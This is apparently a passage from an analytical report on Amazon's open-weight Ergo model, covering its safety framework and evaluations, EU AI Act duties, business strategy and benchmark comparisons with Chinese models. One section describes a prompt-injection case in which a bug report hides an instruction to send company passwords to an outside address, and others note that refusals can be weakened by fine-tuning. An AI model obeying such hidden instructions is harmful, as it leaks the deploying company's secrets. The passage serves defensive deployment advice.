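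Publishing the weights also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can study the model without asking Amazon for access. But a researcher who measures how easily Ergo's refusals can be removed may break the licence's ban on bypassing safeguards.

### Amazon's safety framework

Amazon published the framework in 2025, for the AI summit in Paris. It sets a "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas:

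| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | give interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research | replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks |

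For weapons and cyber operations, Amazon counts only "material uplift", meaning help beyond what people can get from public research and tools such as internet search. Testers measure uplift by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. If 10 per cent of people succeed with ordinary tools and 14 per cent succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 4 percentage points. Amazon does not specify how much uplift is material.

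Before releasing a frontier model, Amazon has to run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most the model can do in each area, and then a "safeguards evaluation" to test whether the protections are adequate. If a model reaches a threshold, the testers must report this to the senior vice president for the development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. In that case, Amazon may not deploy the model until senior leaders have approved its safeguards, and no outsider has a vote. For Ergo, the senior vice president would presumably be Peter DeSantis, who is also responsible for the model's commercial success.

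Amazon wrote most of this framework with hosted models in mind. Three of the safeguards it lists affect the weights: screening the training data, training the model to refuse, and making it resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Filters and incident response depend on Amazon running the model. The framework's security measures are meant to keep outsiders from getting the weights. If a model reached a threshold and was safe only because of its filters, Amazon could not release the weights without breaking its own rules.

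### What Amazon published for Nova

The framework applies to all frontier models that Amazon develops, so it should cover Ergo, which Amazon calls a "frontier open-weights model". But the 12 benchmarks in the announcement measure useful work rather than safety. Cornelißen, who used Amazon's documentation on Hugging Face and Bedrock, mentions no safety results either, but his main subject was the licence. Amazon may have run the required evaluations without publishing them.

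Amazon has published such evaluations for two closed models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) covered Nova Premier, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered its successor. The second report came out eight weeks after Nova 2 Lite's release, so one on Ergo may still follow. A late report does limited harm for a closed model, because Amazon can add filters if the results are bad. A late report on Ergo would not affect the copies already in use.

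The Nova 2 Lite report shows what is missing for Ergo. These are some of its results, in per cent:

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous knowledge of biology) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous knowledge of chemistry) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA (finding the error in a laboratory procedure) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving problems in virus experiments) | 15 | 30 | 29 |
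| Cybench (security puzzles, with guidance) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Nova 2 Lite did better on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1 per cent even with internet access. But answering questions about experiments is much easier than carrying them out, and a test like this can't show whether a non-expert with the model could make a weapon.

Amazon commissioned an uplift study of Nova 2 Lite from Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants. The study put the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological part, where the model improved the scientific and technical side of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Neither measure would prevent misuse of a downloaded copy of Ergo, so a similar finding for Ergo would have forced Amazon to choose between retraining the model, accepting the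 risk and keeping the weights private.

Nova 2 Lite solved six of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with guidance and four without. Security experts then tested it on practice networks, first on its own and then with their help, and concluded that it stayed below the threshold. These results are weak evidence about Ergo, which is built for programming, so cyber operations are probably the area where Ergo's own results would be most informative.

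The threshold for automated research requires a model to replace human researchers entirely. To test Nova 2 Lite against it, Amazon gave the model a set of machine-learning tasks. In one, the model designed a series of networks but did not train them. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the transcripts and scores and agreed that the model was below the threshold, though it relied mainly on results that Amazon supplied. The threshold is high, and Ergo is far behind the best closed models on FrontierML, so Ergo is very likely below it too.

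### How other makers test open-weight models

OpenAI set a higher standard in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before releasing them, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. This is the right kind of test for published weights because it does not assume the safeguards will stay in place.

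The cloud company Ubicloud writes that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude, the closed model, did better both on fixed tests and on tests in which an automated attacker adapted its approach. One reason was that the open-weight models sometimes wrote the forbidden content in their reasoning before refusing in their final answer. A test that grades only the answer would miss this. Ergo also reasons before it answers, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can read all of its reasoning.

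### What falls to those who run Ergo

Millward reports that AWS makes customers who download, fine-tune or self-host Ergo responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their deployments. This includes protecting the data the model handles and setting up "appropriate operational controls". The six outside companies that *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* lists as hosts have the same responsibilities, unless they pass them on to their customers.

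For a programming agent, the most important control is to limit what it can reach. If a company lets Ergo fix bugs that customers report, an attacker could submit a report with a hidden instruction to copy the company's passwords to an outside address. The model receives the report and its real instructions as one stream of text, and may follow the hidden instruction. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for Ergo. A careful company would run the agent on an isolated machine without passwords, block most internet access, keep a record of its actions and have a person approve changes before they go live.

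The company should also repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals. A small company may find safety testing harder than running the model, and it has no baseline without a published evaluation from Amazon.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a threshold Ergo would have passed after training on about 300 billion tokens.

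The EU AI Act fully or partly exempts research models and models under a free and open-source licence, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains. The open-source exemption removes the duties to keep documentation and inform other companies, but not the duties on copyright and training data. Ergo almost certainly does not qualify, because Amazon requires large hosts to have a separate commercial agreement, and the Commission does not accept a licence that requires one for particular uses. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions for safety, so the ban on attacking computer systems might be allowed.

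The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ergo would reach this threshold after about 30 trillion tokens of pretraining alone. Post-training and generating synthetic data also count, and if they added 20 per cent to the pretraining compute, Ergo would reach the threshold with about 25 trillion tokens. Competing models' token counts fall on both sides of these figures, so Ergo could be above or below the threshold.

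If Ergo's training compute is above the limit, Amazon would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Amazon could argue that Ergo poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, but even a true open-source licence would not exempt it from these duties. The Commission can also classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. It has to publish a list of the models classified this way, which may eventually show whether Ergo is one of them.

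A company that fine-tunes Ergo could become subject to some of these duties. Under the guidelines, this normally happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. Companies can't know that figure for Ergo, and in such cases the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 operations. Reaching it would take training Ergo on about 100 billion tokens, far more than most companies would use.

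### Whether the release adds much risk

Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public when Amazon released Ergo, and it does better on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's announcement. Withholding Ergo would therefore not have stopped anyone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model, because they could have used Kimi. This is the marginal-risk argument, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the danger of a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

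Amazon's framework contains a version of this argument, because it counts only the uplift a model provides beyond public tools. It does not specify whether those tools include other companies' open-weight models. If they do, the thresholds rise each time a rival publishes a stronger model, and Ergo could cross one only if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Critics reply that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the one before, none adds much, but the last is 63 per cent more capable than the starting point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the previous release, so no one has to justify the total increase. A defender of Ergo can answer that this is a reason to set limits for all developers, and that Amazon would achieve little by holding back alone.

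The argument also depends on comparing the right abilities. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests, including the one with the longest tasks, and a long cyberattack may have more in common with those tasks than with office work. A lead in programming also doesn't show which model knows more about pathogens. The comparison with Kimi makes it unlikely that Ergo greatly increases the overall risk, but measuring how much it adds would require testing both models in biology and cybersecurity with their safeguards removed.

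## Why Amazon gives away a model: its business strategy

Amazon's main AI business is selling computing, and it earns money whether customers run Ergo, Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Giving Ergo away can increase use of Amazon's data centres and its own chips. It also makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, two suppliers in which it has agreed to invest up to $83 billion.

### From Nova to Ergo

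In December 2024, Amazon launched its closed Nova models for text, images and video. It sold them on Bedrock alongside other companies' models, usually at a lower price. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said at the time that the company's own engineers used Claude, Llama and Mistral as well as in-house models. He concluded that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world" (Fortune (2024)).

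In the same month, Amazon founded a lab in San Francisco to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to GeekWire, the lab began with several dozen people from the start-up Adept and grew to about 80.

A year later Amazon added Nova 2 and Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data at several stages of a Nova model's training. Reddit, Sony and Booking.com were among the first customers, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025).

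Two weeks after that launch, in a memo to employees that Amazon published, Jassy combined the company's work on models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis. One of his reasons was the benefit of optimising models, chips and cloud software together. DeSantis had led Amazon's server-rental service, EC2, when it opened in 2006, and had arranged the purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Rohit Prasad, who had led the work on Nova, left the company.

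Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, took over the team that builds the base models. He had joined Amazon in 2024 from Covariant, a robotics start-up he co-founded. Faisal writes that Amazon assembled FMR 11 months before Ergo's release, which would be about January 2026. Jassy already mentions a frontier model research team in his memo, so Amazon probably built FMR around an existing group.

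DeSantis admitted in June that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July Amazon cut jobs across its AGI organisation and closed the San Francisco site. The lab's head, David Luan, had already left, along with more than a dozen others who had come from Adept.

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* called the closure the clearest sign yet that Amazon had stepped back from the race to build the best models. In *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, Millward (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said the company was "sharpening our focus". Ergo's release less than five months later supports Amazon's account, because Amazon had given up most of its models to concentrate on one. But Ergo still trails the best closed models by a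 wide margin on long tasks.

Little is left of the original Nova family. At the end of July, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had stopped developing Nova Premier, Omni, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel, a status some employees called "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". AWS had already scheduled Premier, Canvas and Reel to be switched off in September but had set no date for Omni, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. Nova Act, which operates a web browser, stayed on sale after the lab that made it closed. The reports don't list Nova 2 Lite among the models Amazon is winding down.

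### How a free model can make money

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) describes how technology companies exploit this by trying to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. Models are a complement to the computing that Amazon sells.

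How much Amazon earns depends on where the customer runs the model:

| What the customer does | What Amazon earns |
|---|---|
| Uses Claude or GPT on Bedrock | The price, less the model maker's share |
| Uses Ergo on Bedrock | The whole price |
| Runs Ergo on servers rented from AWS | The rent |
| Runs Ergo on its own servers or with another host | Nothing directly |

A cheaper sale can therefore be more profitable. In an invented example, a customer pays $100 for Claude on Bedrock. Amazon spends $30 on computing and passes $60 on to Anthropic, which leaves it $10. If the customer moves the same work to Ergo for $50, at the same computing cost, Amazon keeps $20. The result depends on the model maker's share, which is not public. If Amazon passed on only $40, it would keep $30 from the Claude sale and earn $10 less when the customer switched.

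Ergo's training run was probably a small expense by Amazon's standards. The 5 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations estimated earlier for pretraining would take 1.5 to 3.4 million GPU-hours on B200s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. At $5 per GPU-hour, that is $8 million to $17 million. Salaries, post-training and failed experiments very likely cost much more.

Amazon forecasts capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, according to *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). If everything it buys lasts five years, the spending averages $44 billion a year, and a model that put 0.1 per cent of that to better use would be worth about $44 million annually. Part of the money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the comparison shows why Amazon can treat a model as a way of selling something much bigger.

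This reasoning holds only if Amazon has spare computing capacity. When its data centres are full, a new Ergo customer uses capacity that another customer would have paid for. Capacity already seems to limit Turbo mode, since DeSantis said in his keynote that Amazon would add more in the new year.

Even with full data centres, Amazon gains if Ergo moves work from NVIDIA's chips to Amazon's. NVIDIA's gross margin is roughly 70 to 75 per cent, so most of what Amazon pays for a GPU is NVIDIA's mark-up. Herrera points out that customers are especially sensitive to price when they run models, and that running models ties them less to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, than training does. Ergo also gives Amazon's chip designers a large model they can study and change freely. Amazon told Fortune that it post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included Trainium, but that statement doesn't cover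 pretraining.

The last row of the table is the weak point in the strategy, because any host can compete for the business of running a free model. Amazon's licence limits how much of that business Amazon loses by requiring larger hosts to make an agreement with the company first.

### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

When DeSantis took over in December 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI had a $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both relationships grew several times larger in the next few months:

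| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | Up to $33 billion, of which $20 billion is conditional | Up to $50 billion, of which $35 billion was conditional when announced |
| Spending promised to AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | $38 billion over seven years, plus $100 billion over eight |
| Date of the latest large deal | April 2026 | February 2026 |

In July, The Decoder reported in *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* that the two investments could total more than $100 billion. The announced amounts add up to $83 billion, so the higher figure may include later deals or a rise in the value of the stakes.

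If the two companies spread their promised spending evenly, Amazon would receive about $28 billion a year. Ergo is unlikely to earn anything comparable soon. With five input tokens for every output token, Bedrock charges an average of $1.33 per million tokens for Ergo without caching, or $0.57 if 95 per cent of the input comes from a cache. At those prices, Amazon would have to sell between 750 trillion and 1,800 trillion tokens to bring in $1 billion.

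Ergo is more valuable to Amazon as an alternative to its suppliers' models. A cloud company without a good model of its own must accept its suppliers' prices and terms. With Ergo, Amazon can offer customers another model if Anthropic raises its prices or runs short of capacity. Amazon can credibly threaten to do this only for work Ergo does well. On AI SWE, part of Amazon's internal test set, Ergo fails more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so a lot of customers would pay more to stay with Claude.

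### The pitch to businesses

Amazon presented Ergo to buyers who had become worried about their AI bills. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. In a Capgemini survey that Millward cites, 59 per cent of senior executives said AI spending had gone well over budget or expectations, by 24 per cent on average.

According to Gillin, DeSantis promised that Ergo's low price was not an introductory offer and would change only when Amazon found a way to make AI even cheaper for its customers. Amazon can still change the price despite that promise. Competition from other hosts protects customers better, because they can take the same model elsewhere.

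Companies were already moving towards open-weight models before Ergo. The data company Databricks makes Unity Gateway, software that manages its customers' requests to AI models. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Unity Gateway rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Their share of spending must be much lower, because they are cheaper. If closed models cost five times as much per token, open-weight models would account for about 8 per cent of spending in November.

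The second part of the pitch was speed, with Turbo mode as the main selling point, and the third was control. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told companies on X to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products".

Amazon's retirement of Nova models shows why customers might want control over the models they use. Bedrock was due to stop serving Nova Premier on 14 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Premier*, and Nova Canvas on 30 September. After those dates, requests to the models fail unless the customer has a private arrangement, and AWS does not automatically move customers to a newer model. A company that had built a product on Nova Canvas had to change its code and test a replacement, whereas one that built on Ergo could keep running its own copy of the model.

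Fine-tuning is harder than the pitch suggests, as Amazon argued a year earlier. While promoting Nova Forge in December 2025, Prasad called customising an open-weight model an imperfect solution, because companies add their own data without access to the original training data (SiliconANGLE (2025)). If a bank trains a model only on its own documents, the parameters shift to suit them, and the model may get worse at programming or following instructions. Mixing in some of the original data limits the damage. Nova Forge made this possible, but Amazon has not published Ergo's training data. Companies can mix in public text and code instead, or make smaller changes to the model, and should test it on its old tasks afterwards.

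Other announcements at re:Invent supported the same plan. Amazon introduced features for governing and securing agents, which companies need before they let a model work for long periods without supervision. It also promoted its NVIDIA clusters alongside its own chips, which Herrera calls "playing both sides". Customers who prefer another model or chip can still buy it from Amazon.

### The "context exhaust" argument

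Amazon designed Ergo partly for companies that want to protect their prompts and data, or "context exhaust", according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. For example, an agent that repairs a billing program may send source code, customer records from error logs, and engineers' corrections to the company hosting the model.

The 50-step agent in the earlier cost example produces a history of about 118,000 tokens per task. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a month would show its host about 118 million tokens of its work each month, or about 900 novels' worth. A model supplier could learn from this material which solutions succeed, use them as training examples, and perhaps build a product that competes with its customer's.

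The main objection is that contracts already forbid most of this. Amazon promises not to store Bedrock customers' data or train on it, even when they use other companies' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms also exclude training on customers' data by default. A company that trusts these promises gains little privacy by switching to Ergo.

A company that doesn't trust a host with its data has to run Ergo itself or find a host it trusts. If it uses Ergo on Bedrock, it sends that data to Amazon, which both made the model and hosts it. Retailers, film studios and delivery companies may see Amazon as a more dangerous competitor than Anthropic.

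The argument is more convincing when applied to a company's use of its own records. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Ergo's licence has no such restriction, so a company can fine-tune its copy of Ergo on records of its agents' successful attempts. A company with many similar tasks could end up with a model that does them better than the original.

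### How Amazon's own engineers choose

Amazon has not replaced Claude with Ergo internally. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip business, told TechCrunch that his engineers sometimes like using Claude, and that they choose Ergo when "the time per task and cost per task are the main objective".

Amazon's results on AI SWE help explain this rule. Ergo costs $1.41 per task there and solves 65.4 per cent. Suppose a team tries Ergo first and passes only the failures to a closed model that costs *c* dollars per task. The average cost is

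1.41 + 0.346 × *c*

Trying Ergo first saves money whenever the closed model costs more than $2.16 per task. But someone has to check whether each attempt worked. If that takes $10 of a developer's time per attempt, trying Ergo first saves money only when the closed model costs more than about $7.45 per task.

Trying Ergo first is much harder to justify for very long tasks, because it solves only 20.5 per cent of the tasks in Ultra Long Horizon. With the same $10 for checking, it would save money only if the closed model cost more than $39 per task, even ignoring the cost of running Ergo. Automatic tests make Ergo more attractive because they find failures cheaply. A company could sensibly use Ergo for routine, well-tested changes and Claude for large projects, and if it runs both on Bedrock, Amazon earns money from both.

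### Reactions from partners and analysts

Chris Jangareddy, who works on Deloitte's partnership with AWS, called Ergo "a step in the right direction". Deloitte helps clients choose between open-weight and closed models, and in September it opened a practice for building software with open-weight ones. Sharan Gurunathan of the IT company Presidio told Millward that Amazon's release "reaffirms" the market's direction.

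Presidio's own experiments, however, are moving toward models smaller than Ergo. It has found that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters can do a good amount of work, especially in coding. It is starting a trial that gives about 50 engineers who use the most tokens laptops powerful enough to run small models. Ergo won't fit on a laptop, so if such trials succeed, small models will take work from Ergo as well as from closed models.

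Both companies are AWS partners that sell advice on adopting AI, so their approval is weak evidence of demand. Amazon does not appear to have named any customer that already uses Ergo, though it named seven for Nova Forge when that product launched a year earlier.

The independent analysts Herrera interviewed were less enthusiastic. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thinks Amazon has decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester said the model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He sees Amazon as making its own version of something it already sells for others, a familiar move for the company. Gualtieri and Jangareddy both attributed part of Ergo's appeal to customers' wish for an alternative to Chinese models.

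### Dependence on Amazon's hardware

Customers must choose between Amazon's highest speed and full control. Turbo mode runs only on Amazon's chips, so a company that downloads the weights is limited to the speed of its own hardware. A company whose product depends on 2,200 tokens per second will find it hard to leave AWS, even though it is free to take the model elsewhere.

Customers still depend less on Amazon than they would on the provider of a closed model. A company that leaves AWS can run Ergo on NVIDIA's chips, though more slowly, without rewriting its prompts or repeating its fine-tuning. Turbo's advantage may also shrink as other models reach similar speeds, including those Amazon plans to run on Trainium3SR.

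### Whether Amazon will keep publishing weights

Amazon does not appear to have promised that Ergo's successors will be open-weight. Customers have some reason for caution, since Amazon stopped developing most of the Nova family less than two years after launching it. Meta, long the best-known American maker of open-weight models, has also changed course and now builds closed ones too.

Amazon could also have less reason to publish its weights if its models improve. Publishing Ergo costs Amazon few sales because customers who want the best model would have bought Claude or GPT anyway. Amazon could charge a high price for a model that beat both, but it would lose much of that revenue if other hosts could offer the model too. DeSantis said in June that he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year.

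On the other hand, Amazon would still profit from selling computing power, and a strong open-weight model would put pressure on its suppliers' prices. Customers who already have Ergo can keep using it whatever Amazon decides. But Ergo will fall behind newer models, and a company that wants its own copy of an up-to-date model may have to switch to another developer's.

### The conflict with Amazon's partners

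Anthropic and OpenAI sell models on Bedrock and rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon owns shares in both. With Ergo, Amazon also competes with them for programming work, one of their most important markets. Amazon decides how prominently Bedrock and Kiro display each model, so it could steer customers towards Ergo, on which it keeps the whole price. Jassy's part in raising security concerns about Anthropic's models with the US government in June makes the relationship more awkward.

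Amazon has strong reasons not to push Ergo too hard as a replacement for Claude. Every customer who switches slightly reduces the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic also uses other companies' clouds and could expand there instead, which might cost Amazon far more than Ergo brings in. For now, the conflict is limited because Ergo is weak on the hardest tasks. The work it can take from Claude is mostly work where customers care more about price than about getting the best result.

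## Ergo and the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models

Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model on most tests, but it still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cornelißen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Ergo scores 38. Inkling 2 Small, the best American open-weight model before Ergo, scores 31. Ergo has therefore narrowed the gap between the two countries' best open-weight models on this index from 16 points to 9.

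### The main models and their makers

| Model | Maker | Country | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 3 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 1.6 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion in the previous version, GLM-5.2 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 1.1 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 816 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | United States | 594 billion |
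| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | United States | 550 billion |
| Beam | Reflection AI | United States | 501 billion |

Beijing-based Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October and had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Unlike Ergo, it accepts images. It is also much harder to run, because in a 4-bit format like Ergo's, its 3 trillion parameters would take up about 1.6 TB. That is more than the memory of eight B200 GPUs, while Ergo needs less than half of that memory. The sizes of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are from Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro dates from April and may not be the company's newest large model.

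Four of the five American models came out within seven weeks. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Reflection AI, a New York company, released Beam a day later. The company has deals with several US government agencies, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line test in Amazon's table, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), which used the companies' own scores. Inkling 2 Small followed in November and Ergo on 1 December.

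Reflection hoped to compete on cost by training Beam to finish tasks with fewer tokens. Its target was GLM-5.2, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon compared Beam with the newer GLM-5.3, which does better on all 12 tests. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on every test except GDPval-AA.

### How Chinese makers came to lead

Until late 2024, the best-known open-weight models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and came close to the leading closed models of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 reasoned at length before answering, as OpenAI's closed o1 model had started doing only four months earlier. Meta's next family, Llama 4, disappointed many developers that spring, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed.

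By the end of April 2026, the three highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro 54 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52. Moonshot extended the lead in July with Kimi K3, which ranked third among all open and closed models.

*Kimi K3*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 to switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies. Moonshot, by contrast, reached the same position with K3 by steadily improving known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and the simulated environments in which agents practise. Its success is therefore harder to dismiss as a lucky lead in one technique. Interconnects estimates that K3 cut the lag behind the best American closed models from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

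Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish weights. Many foreign customers won't send their data to a service in China, but they may use a Chinese model on their own servers or through a local host. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain, since customers already pay them for access to their closed models.

### Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table below uses Amazon's scores. The last column compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best American open-weight model before Ergo. That model is Muse Spark Open on AutomationBench-AA and Inkling 2 Small on every other test.

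| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo's lead or deficit | Best earlier American model's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (internal) | 65.4 | 58.6 | +6.8 | −7.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (internal) | 20.5 | 13.1 | +7.4 | −7.1 |
| Code Quality (internal) | 32.1 | 28.1 | +4.0 | −1.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | +2.2 | −3.4 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | −0.6 | −11.9 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
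| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | −3.3 | −23.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | −3.7 | −10.6 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | −5.1 | −20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | −14.4 | −32.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | −17.1 | −50.4 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo) | 1615 | 1672 | −57 | −145 |

Ergo leads Kimi K3.1 Pro on four tests. Three are Amazon's internal tests, where Ergo is most likely to have an advantage, and its lead on the fourth, FrontierSWE v2, is too small to mean much. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead on the other eight public tests, though the two are practically level on ProgramBench. The difference on Briefcase-AA is also modest, with ratings that imply Ergo would win about 42 per cent of direct comparisons.

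Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly better than Ergo on the two Terminal-Bench tests. It solved the equivalent of about 11 more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 10 more of the 70 in Terminal-Bench Science. Either difference could be partly due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain two large differences in the same direction. Amazon ran both models on both tests itself and had no reason to favor a competitor.

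Before Ergo, the best American models trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on all 12 tests. On the eight public tests scored out of 100, they trailed by an average of 19.3 points. Ergo trails by an average of 5.6, which closes about 70 per cent of that gap.

This improvement would be misleading if Amazon had run Inkling 2 Small badly, but an independent result suggests that it didn't, at least on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the change was largest. Amazon measured 12.9 for Inkling, and Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives 13.

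Ergo also has nearly twice as many total parameters as Inkling 2 Small and more than three times as many active ones, so some of its lead may come from size rather than better training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, has nearly three times as many parameters as Ergo, so a company that can afford only one server with eight B200s might reasonably choose Ergo even if it thinks Kimi is better.

### The gap on the Artificial Analysis index

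Ergo closes less of the gap on the index than on Amazon's table, which covers a narrower range of abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Ergo by nine points on the index. Under the index's weights, Kimi's advantage on the two Terminal-Bench tests accounts for nearly four of those points, and AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA add less than one. The remaining four or five points come from tests that Amazon did not report, such as those of factual knowledge and physics.

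Older scores give a rough idea of how the gap has changed. Each row compares two models on the same version of the index, or on versions that differ only slightly:

| Date in 2026 | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 48 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| July | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 38 | Kimi K3, 57 | 19 |
| November | Inkling 2 Small, 31 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 16 |
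| December | Ergo, 38 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 9 |

The June scores are from The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. For July, Counterpoint Research gives Nemotron's score, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives Kimi K3's.

The rows can't be compared exactly, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Nemotron 3 Ultra's score fell by ten points between June and July, though the model did not get worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 47 after a new version of the index replaced the old one around 1 November. A nine-point gap on the current index may therefore represent a larger or smaller difference in performance than it did in the summer. The overall pattern is still fairly clear. NVIDIA came close to the Chinese leaders in June, Moonshot pulled far ahead in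 July, and Amazon has since closed part of the gap.

Europe is further behind on this index. Mistral Large 4, from France, had a score of 26 in early November, according to Raschka (2026).

Ergo also ranks fourth among open-weight models on the Agent Arena Index, which reflects users' experience, though EconoTimes adds that it ranks third for work, coding and steering (presumably how well a model follows a user's corrections). The three models ahead of it overall must come from outside the United States and are most likely Chinese.

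### DeepSeek and other missing models

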